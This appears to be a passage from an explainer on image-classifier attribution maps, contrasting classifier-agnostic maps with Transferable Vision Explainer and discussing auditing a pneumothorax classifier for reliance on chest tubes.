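The classifier used to train the map is trained on images with the best evidence removed, so it may learn to use faint clues that an ordinary classifier never needs. The map can therefore mark evidence that none of the networks in use relies on.

A shared explainer can better reflect an individual network if its calculation uses that network. Transferable Vision Explainer (TVE, 2024) learns in advance how parts of an image contribute to the features of a general-purpose encoder, then explains classifiers built on such encoders without training on their data. If the calculation includes the classifiers' final layers, TVE can still distinguish two classifiers that share an encoder, such as one that uses a feature responding to the horse and one that uses a feature responding to the watermark. But if fine-tuning has changed the encoder, what TVE learned may describe the old encoder better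 than the new one. Covering pixels is again a way to check.

Żołna and colleagues suggest using their method on medical images, because a doctor may want to see everything in a scan that could affect the diagnosis. A map for that purpose should include evidence even if a particular classifier ignores it. An auditor who suspects that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest tubes instead needs a map specific to that classifier. The tube is useful evidence, so a map of everything any classifier could use should highlight it whether or not this classifier uses it.
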